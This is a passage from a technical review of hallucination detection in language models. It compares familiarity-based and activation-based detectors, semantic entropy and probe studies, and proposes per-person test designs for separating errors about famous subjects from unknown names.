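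Odd spelling raises the exact-match detector's rate by 75 points in known names but by only 5 in unknown ones. The average effects, 40 points for odd spelling and 45 for unknown names, are misleading because they suggest that the detector responds moderately to both. Researchers should therefore report all four rates. The rate for misspelled famous names matters most because it is the only one on which the familiarity and exact-match detectors differ much.

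A detector can fire often on misspelled famous names because it responds to the odd spelling or because it responds to the model's failure to answer, which some typos do cause. Suppose the model answers correctly for 70 of 100 misspelled famous names, and two detectors each fire on 29 of the 100. One fires on 25 of the 30 names the model now gets wrong and 4 of the 70 it gets right. The other fires on 9 of the 30 and 20 of the 70. The first detector is a useful warning that a typo has blocked the answer, while the second fires at almost the same rate whether or not the model can answer. Neither is detecting a knowledge gap, because the model answers correctly about these people when their names are spelled correctly.

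Researchers need more names to detect small differences. With 100 names in each group, rates of 5% and 12% could still differ by chance. Testing the same famous people's names in both spellings helps, because the researcher can then count how often the detector's result changes for the same person.

### Famous, obscure and invented names in Polish

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a July 2026 preprint by Brzezinka, covers a good part of this design. He tested four chat models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, on 504 names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each type had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names. The famous athletes include the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented names follow normal Polish patterns, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz".

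Each model read a Polish prompt that asked who the person was, or what the place was for cities, and requested a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka recorded the MLP activations at the last token of the prompt. That token is the same for every name, so the name's spelling affects its activations less directly than those of the name's own tokens.

He started from the idea that recalling something familiar might involve strong activity in a few neurons, while making something up might spread the activity out. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, its share of the layer's total activity is

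$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and the two measures of spread are the inverse participation ratio and the entropy of these shares:

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2 \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

When four neurons are equally active, each has a share of 0.25, the IPR is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If one neuron has 90% of the activity and another has 10%, the IPR rises to 0.82 and the entropy falls to 0.33. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives an effective number of active neurons, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. Neither measure needs training, but Brzezinka used the labels to choose the better measure and the best layer for each comparison.

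The resulting AUROCs for separating famous from invented names were between 0.95 and 1.00 for every model and every type of name. A linear probe on the residual stream reached 0.99 to 1.00. The two measures still separated famous from obscure names with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. The table shows the results for athletes, along with the AUROC a detector could achieve by counting the name's tokens.

| Model | Famous vs invented: spread | Token count | Famous vs obscure: spread | Token count |
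| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.681 | 0.989 | 0.694 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.681 | 0.994 | 0.694 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.612 | 1.000 | 0.518 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.612 | 0.971 | 0.518 |

Choosing the best layer inflates a score, so Brzezinka shuffled the labels thousands of times and repeated the whole selection each time. For the spread measures, 95% of the shuffled runs scored below about 0.71. When he chose the layer and measure using half of the athletes and tested that choice on the other half, the scores for separating famous from invented names were still 0.93 to 0.97.

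The famous and obscure names all belong to real people or places, so the oddness of invented names can't explain that result. Brzezinka considers this the strongest evidence that the signal tracks familiarity. But for athletes in the two smaller models, token count separates famous names from obscure ones slightly better than from invented ones, so using real names didn't remove the difference in length. The 7B and 11B models provide better evidence, because token count is close to chance with their tokenizer (0.518) and the measures of spread still reach 1.000 and 0.971. Token count is also at chance for famous and invented writers, where the measures reach 0.95 to 0.98.

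The signal isn't purely about familiarity either. If it were, it should hardly separate obscure athletes from invented ones, since the models know almost nothing about both groups, but the AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.82. Brzezinka treats this separation as an upper limit on how much the form of the names contributes, which seems too strong. It may limit how much the oddness of invented names contributes, but famous names could differ in form from both other groups, for instance by consisting of more common tokens.

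The wording of the question also affects the results. A probe trained on one type of person worked almost perfectly on the others, with AUROCs of at least 0.985. Results involving cities were sometimes much worse. In the 7B model, a probe trained on cities reached an AUROC of only 0.637 on athletes. The question about cities was also worded differently from the rest, so Brzezinka asked about cities and writers again with the same wording, "What do you know about…?"

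A probe trained on writers now reached an AUROC of 0.999 or more on cities in every model. A probe trained on cities and tested on writers reached 0.978 in the smallest model but only 0.816 in the largest. The different question therefore explains why probes had transferred poorly to cities. It doesn't fully explain why probes trained on cities had transferred poorly, and those probes had produced the worst results. Anyone who trains a detector on one question template should expect to test it on others.

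### What the same models answered

Brzezinka also checked whether the models could answer correctly about the athletes. Each model gave five answers per athlete, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged those about famous athletes by two standards. The strict standard required only that an answer be factually correct. The lenient standard required the right person and sport and no important invented achievements, but allowed omissions and answers cut off by the length limit. The table counts athletes for whom all five answers passed.

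| Model | Famous vs invented: AUROC | Strict: correct of 42 | Lenient: correct of 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 | 33 |

In these models, recognising an athlete does not guarantee knowing reliable facts about them. The smallest model separates famous athletes from invented ones almost as well as the largest, but it can rarely describe the famous ones without an error. It often identifies the person correctly but invents an achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. Some answers fail the strict grading only because they were cut off, but even under lenient grading, the number of correct descriptions rises from 6 to 33 with model size, while the AUROC stays near its maximum.

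A harder test for the activations is to separate the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. The results were inconsistent. In the 11B model, the probe reached 0.929 with the lenient labels, but only nine athletes counted as wrong. The best measure of spread reached 0.681, about the same as the entropy of the first word of the answer (0.701). In the 1.5B model, where 19 athletes had at least three correct answers and 23 didn't, the probe reached only 0.584. Brzezinka concludes that he hasn't demonstrated a reliable signal for correct answers.

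He reports better results for semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. It predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But those figures cover all 126 athletes, and the models are nearly always wrong about the obscure and invented ones. A detector of unfamiliar names would also do well on that set, so the comparison doesn't show that semantic entropy is better at finding errors about famous people.

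The signal also had almost no effect on whether the Bielik models answered. Of their 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, two were refusals, both from the 11B model, and one was a hedge. Asking for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but it doesn't prevent them. With the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones.

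The Gemma models also provide a check on the main result, which otherwise rests on a single model family. The signal was weaker in them, with average AUROCs for famous against invented names of 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the 12B model. It was weakest for athletes and musicians, since many of the famous ones are known mainly in Poland. This would be expected if the signal depends on what each model's training data contained about a name.

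The study is also limited by its single author and small groups, and its tests of correct answers and refusals cover only athletes. Claude models did all the judging, so a shared gap in their knowledge of Polish sport could affect every count of correct answers.

The study's main gap for the crossed test is that every name has normal spelling, so it can't show whether "Robert Lewandowksi" would look like Lewandowski or like an invented player. Misspellings of the famous names would be easy to add, but the model would have to be asked a different question. Even the 11B model fully met the strict standard for only 19 famous athletes, too few to tell whether a typo had kept the model from recalling a fact. Asking which sport each person played would probably give many more usable pairs.

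## Testing the signal where the name is familiar but the answer is wrong

The prompt about Obama's birthplace is a hard case for a familiarity detector because the name is famous and correctly spelled, yet the model answers "Chicago". A latent for unknown names would not be expected to be active on it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name contributed to the wrong answer about Karpathy's paper. Brzezinka looked for a signal that separates right from wrong answers about famous Polish athletes, but he had only 42 of them and the results were inconsistent. Cheang and colleagues studied such errors with 12,293 questions about people.

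### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the name

The researchers took facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata and turned each one into a sentence for the model to finish, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They avoided facts that a model can often guess from the look of a name, such as citizenship. The base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B completed each sentence with their most probable answer.

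The researchers then ran each question again with attention to the name's tokens blocked, so that the rest of the model could not read the name. They compared the next-token probabilities with those of the normal run. If $P$ is the normal distribution, $Q$ is the distribution with the name blocked and $M$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t P_t \log \frac{P_t}{M_t} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_t Q_t \log \frac{Q_t}{M_t}$$

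which is zero if blocking the name changes nothing. Suppose a model considers only three first names for somebody's father, and gives each of them a third of the probability when it can't read the person's name. If it normally gives one of them 90% and the others 5% each, the divergence is 0.18. If it normally gives them 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is only 0.002.

Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as their threshold. They call a wrong answer above it an associated hallucination, because the model produced it from something it had linked to the person, as with Obama and Chicago. They call all other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations. In their example, a model with no relevant facts about Brenda Johnston gives "Portland" as her birthplace.

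| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on a fairly strict threshold. Some correct answers fall below the average for correct answers, so some errors classed as unassociated may depend on the name as much as those correct answers do.

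Neither label establishes whether the model has stored the right fact, because the researchers asked each question in only one wording.

### What the detectors could separate

Inside LLaMA, associated errors look much like correct answers. The activation vectors at the name's tokens are about equally long for both, while for unassociated errors they are about 5% shorter in layers 10 to 15. Attention also carries a strong signal from the name to the final position for correct answers and associated errors, and a weaker one for unassociated errors.

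The pattern is similar at the final position. In the early layers, the activations there are nearly alike for all questions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity falls to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because the model has added information specific to each person. It falls only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tested two detectors that don't use the model's activations: the probability of the answer and the person's monthly Wikipedia page views. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

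| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the name's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five detectors work well on unassociated errors. But page views, which use no information from the model, do almost as well as the probes, so much of what the probes detect may be how well known the person is.

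Page views and answer probability detect associated errors no better than guessing. The probe on the final token does somewhat better, so the activations there contain some information about whether a strongly linked answer is correct, but not enough to be of much use. At one threshold, this kind of probe caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. The version trained on unassociated errors caught 87% of those errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers.

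### Asking several times

The usual comparison for such detectors is semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread across different meanings:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where, in the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. "Honolulu" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" would go into one group. If ten answers name five different cities twice each, the entropy is 1.61. If nine answers are "Chicago" and one is "Honolulu", it is 0.33, and if all ten are "Chicago", it is zero. Semantic entropy can therefore catch errors where the model wavers, but it misses an error that the model repeats every time.

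Cheang and colleagues tested a similar consistency score based on five answers per question. For LLaMA, the score's AUROC was 0.84 on unassociated errors and 0.62 on associated ones, and the results for Mistral were almost the same. Sampling several answers doesn't solve the problem, although 0.62 suggests that the models' answers vary on some associated errors.

### Do the labels build in the result?

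The labels create a circularity problem. An error counts as associated if the name affects the output through attention more than it does for an average correct answer, so these errors are likely to resemble correct answers in how attention treats the name.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention experiments, but reply that their other interventions provide independent support. They corrupted the activations one layer at a time, at the name's tokens and separately at the final token. Both interventions affected the output about as strongly for associated errors as for correct answers, and less strongly for unassociated errors.

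That reply is only partly convincing. Information the model has computed about the person can reach the final position only through attention, so if blocking that attention changes the output a lot, corrupting the name's activations should change it too. The labelling method also tends to select confident errors. In the example of the three first names, the output changed substantially only when the model had given one of them a much higher probability than the others. This probably partly explains why answer probability doesn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

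Page views are better evidence because they weren't used to assign the labels. They distinguish correct answers from unassociated errors but not from associated errors, so the associated errors seem to concern people about as famous as those the model gets right.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) avoids the circularity by grouping questions by how strongly the entities in the question and the answer co-occur. As co-occurrence increased, the models' reported confidence rose and they gave the same answer more often across ten runs, even when they were wrong. All the detectors tested got steadily worse, and most were barely above chance in the group with the strongest co-occurrence. So the main finding doesn't seem to depend on how Cheang and colleagues labelled their errors.

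### Obscure test sets flatter the detector

Cheang and colleagues also divided the people into three groups by page views. The table shows LLaMA's results for the least and most popular groups. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Group | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of all errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% | About 1% |
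| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Suppose a detector fires on 85% of unassociated errors, 10% of associated errors, and 10% of correct answers. Among the least popular people, it catches 84% of all errors. Among the most popular, it catches only 63%, and 71% of the errors it misses are associated ones. Testing the same detector on obscure people therefore makes it look much better.

People presumably ask about famous subjects more often than obscure ones, so results from the popular group should be closer to ordinary use. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't measure what users ask, and few users make requests like the test prompts, such as completing a sentence about somebody's mother. Even in the popular group, most errors are unassociated, so a familiarity detector would catch many of them. But its results on invented or obscure names would greatly overstate how many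 it catches.

### Teaching a model to decline

If associated errors and correct answers look alike inside the model, it should be hard to train the model to decline the errors and not the correct answers. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA in two ways, each using 1,000 errors of one kind, paired with refusals, and 1,000 correct answers for the model to keep.

Training on unassociated errors made the model decline 82% of new questions of that kind. It also declined 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it hadn't learned to tell these two groups apart. When trained directly on associated errors, the model still declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

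Losing correct answers matters most for famous people. Suppose the refusal rates from training on unassociated errors also apply to the most popular group. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers would fall from 48 to about 16, but correct answers would also fall from 52 to about 37, a loss of more than a quarter. About 10 of the 16 remaining errors would be associated. The training would still help, because the model would be right about 69% of the time when it did answer, up from 52%.

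### Predicting success from the question alone

Other work suggests that a model's activations contain more than a measure of familiarity. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly before it had written anything. They recorded the activation vector $h$ at the last token of each question. The difference between the average vector for questions the model answered correctly and the average for those it got wrong gives a direction,

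$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

and the score of a new question is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. Finding the direction takes little data. It worked well with as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the full training set of more than 48,000.

The researchers found the direction using trivia questions and applied it unchanged to other sets. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier on only the question's text, as represented by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models.

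| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B: direction | Text only | Llama 3.3 70B: direction | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.759 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.708 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.770 | 0.568 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.573 |

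The text classifier did better on trivia in five of the six models, perhaps by learning which topics each model is good at, but the direction carried over better to birth years and cities. On birth years, the direction beat the best of the alternatives, which included the model's stated confidence, by 6 to 12 points in every model. The paper's text gives a range of 10 to 22 points, which its table doesn't support. The activations therefore contain information, beyond the question's topic, about how likely the model is to answer correctly.

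That information may still be familiarity. In the birth-year and city sets, only the name changes from one question to the next, so a probe can do well on both by ranking people and cities by how well known they are.

The most extreme scores from Mistral 7B fit this explanation. The correct answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The two wrong answers with the highest scores were about A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882, and the painter Kazimir Malevich. The dataset is also wrong about Malevich, because it gives his birth year as 1962, decades after his death. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as a measure of confidence. They give no separate AUROC for famous people, so these two examples are their only direct evidence about familiar subjects with wrong answers.

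Some models answered "I don't know", which the researchers counted as an error. The questions answered this way tended to have the lowest scores, so they probably raised the AUROCs. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) recommends reporting such responses separately, because existing methods detect them better than made-up answers. In one of its settings, methods based on uncertainty missed half the made-up answers. A detector that reads activations might do better, because internal signals caught more made-up answers than signals from the model's wording did.

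An earlier probe, from *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024), reads a model's activations for a subject and estimates the model's average accuracy on questions about that subject. This can help find subjects the model knows poorly. But all questions about a familiar subject such as Obama get the same estimate, so the probe can't identify which ones the model will get wrong.

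### Checking names as the model writes them

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied probes to the answer instead of the question. As a model writes a long reply, a probe estimates the probability that each token belongs to an unsupported name, date or citation. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because often only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

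To label the training data, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and decide whether the evidence supported it. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Labeling mistakes affect both the training and the measured scores.

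The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the stronger probe together with small weights added to the model (LoRA), while the linear probe leaves the model unchanged.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual replies (LongFact) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical replies (HealthBench) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
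| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Maths problems (MATH) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

With the threshold set so that 10% of supported entities were wrongly flagged, the stronger probe caught 72% of unsupported entities in LongFact replies. At these rates, a reply with 45 supported and 5 unsupported entities would get three or four correct flags and four or five false ones.

Part of this success could again be due to unfamiliar names, this time in the answer, because an invented court case or journal article has a name that the model hasn't seen before. The probes also worked nearly as well on text written by other models, with AUROCs that typically differed from their usual values by 0.02 to 0.04. A probe on one model has no access to how another model recalled a fact, so in those tests it must be responding to the text.

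The trivia and maths results are harder to explain this way. Wrong answers to trivia questions are usually the names of real people and places, and the maths problems contained no entities to check. The training data included trivia but no maths. The probes therefore seem to detect something more general about whether an answer is right, or at least about how uncertain the model is.

It is less clear whether the detectors would flag "Chicago" when it is the wrong answer in a biography of Obama. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors are false relations between real entities, so there is no invented entity to flag. Their labels sometimes cover such errors by marking a longer phrase. Their prompts also include requests for biographies of famous people, but the main results don't separate errors about familiar subjects from invented names.

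The researchers also tried using the probes to make a model decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The researchers then stopped the model and gave a refusal whenever a token's score passed a threshold. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

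### Predicting the answer, right or wrong

In *Token Knowledge*, Wang, Song and Ge (2025) trained probes on intermediate activations to predict whether a specific token would appear in a model's output before the model wrote anything. They report that their method raised prediction accuracy from about 60% to over 90% after training on only a few dozen prompts. The probes also generalised well to out-of-distribution data. Adding them to an existing method for finding the limits of a model's knowledge improved that method's results and cut its computing time by more than 90%.

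These probes measure something more specific than familiarity, because each prediction is about one possible answer and not just the subject. But a prediction counts as correct if the model produces the predicted token, even if it is the wrong answer. If the model is about to write "Chicago" in error, a perfect probe will still predict "Chicago". High accuracy therefore can't show that the probe would warn of an error about a familiar subject.

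A detector could warn of a wrong answer by comparing the answer the model is about to give with the one its activations suggest is right. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes separate probes for each. A "prediction probe" identifies the option the model will choose, often with more than 90% accuracy. A "knowledge probe" identified the correct option more often than the model itself did in both model families tested.

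This is better evidence that probes can read more than familiarity. If all the options answer the same question about the same person, recognising the person doesn't help choose between them. Some of the benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, probably also include familiar subjects with wrong answers. However, the knowledge probe learned from the correct answers to other questions in the same benchmark. Part of its advantage could come from how that benchmark words its correct options, so it would need testing on questions from a different source.

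### Distance from the next-best token

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for classifiers to language models by treating each possible next token as a class. Each token $c$ has a vector $w_c$ in the output table and a constant $b_c$. The token with the highest value of $w_c \cdot z + b_c$ ranks first, where $z$ is the final activation vector.

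One of their scores, fDBD, is based on how far $z$ would have to move before another token drew level with the winner, $\hat{c}$:

$$D(z, c) = \frac{\left| (w_{\hat{c}} - w_c) \cdot z + (b_{\hat{c}} - b_c) \right|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

Suppose $z$ is (3, 1), the winning token's vector is (1, 0), the other token's vector is (0, 1), and the constants are zero. The two tokens then have values of 3 and 1, and $z$ would have to move a distance of 2/√2, or about 1.41, to reach (2, 2), where they tie. The full score divides this distance by the distance between $z$ and the average training vector, then averages over alternative tokens and over the whole answer. A low score suggests an error. The other score, NCI, measures how closely $z$ aligns with the winning token's vector.

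Nobody outside the developer can calculate the average training vector, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point where all tokens have values as nearly equal as possible. For a model with no constants in its output layer, that point is zero. In their case study, this worked better than an average from real examples (an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.63 for NCI). With this change, the scores measure how clearly the model's output favors the tokens it chooses, and they no longer compare an input with the training data, even though they originated in OOD detection.

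Most of the tests involve reasoning. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | fDBD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.632 | 0.606 | 0.692 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.764 |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.729 | 0.647 | 0.762 |

The method adds less than a millisecond per token, whereas semantic entropy requires generating several full answers. The comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy, because it used only three samples per question and because valid chains of reasoning can differ a lot even when they reach the same answer.

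These tests don't show whether the scores can catch a wrong fact about a famous person. The closest test is again TruthfulQA, where both scores had an AUROC of about 0.68, only slightly better than perplexity at 0.64. Liu and colleagues also note that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long. A wrong answer that is closely associated with the name should be especially hard to catch, because if the model strongly favors "Chicago", its activation vector lies far from the point where another city would become the top answer.

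Van Dijk (2026) reports a much higher AUROC on TruthfulQA, 0.89 to 0.91 across three small models, in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*. The method measures how unevenly each attention head spreads its attention over the text, and trains a probe on the results. But van Dijk trained the probe on other TruthfulQA questions, while the scores from Liu and colleagues involve no training. Van Dijk also had only 216 samples, which isn't many for a probe that can draw on hundreds of attention heads. The result is promising, but it needs repeating on misconceptions from another source.

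### Comparing facts about the same person

A more direct test would compare questions about the same person that the model gets right with ones it gets wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers 9 of 10 questions about a famous chemist and 1 of 10 about an obscure one. A detector that uses only the name gives all ten questions about the famous chemist the same low score and all ten about the obscure one the same high score.

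The 10 errors and 10 correct answers make 100 pairs. The error has the higher score in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and has the lower score in one. The overall AUROC is therefore high, at 0.90, but it is exactly 0.5 for either chemist alone because the detector gives every question about that person the same score.

In a language model, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at a name can't depend on anything after it. They are identical in "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and "Barack Obama studied in the city of", although "New York" is wrong in the first sentence and right in the second. A detector that reads only the name's tokens must therefore give both sentences the same score. To catch the error, it would have to read a later position, or the question would have to put the relation before the name.

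A researcher could therefore choose a few hundred well-known people, ask the model 20 or so questions about each, and keep the people for whom it gives both right and wrong answers. Calculating the signal's AUROC for each person and then averaging would remove most of the effect of fame. Some facts about a famous person are still obscure, so it would also help to analyze each kind of question separately.

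The wrong answers should also include near misses. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tests several activation-based scores on errors of increasing severity, and all of them detect the more severe errors better. A birth year that is ten years off may therefore be much harder to detect than one in the wrong century. Detection also varied by subject, and the best AUROC for the most severe errors was 0.92 in maths, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting.

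Finally, the researcher should ask the model each failed question again in several other wordings, to separate failures of recall from likely knowledge gaps. Comparing the detector's scores on these two groups of errors, again for questions about the same person, would show whether the detector responds to missing facts or to wrong answers in general.
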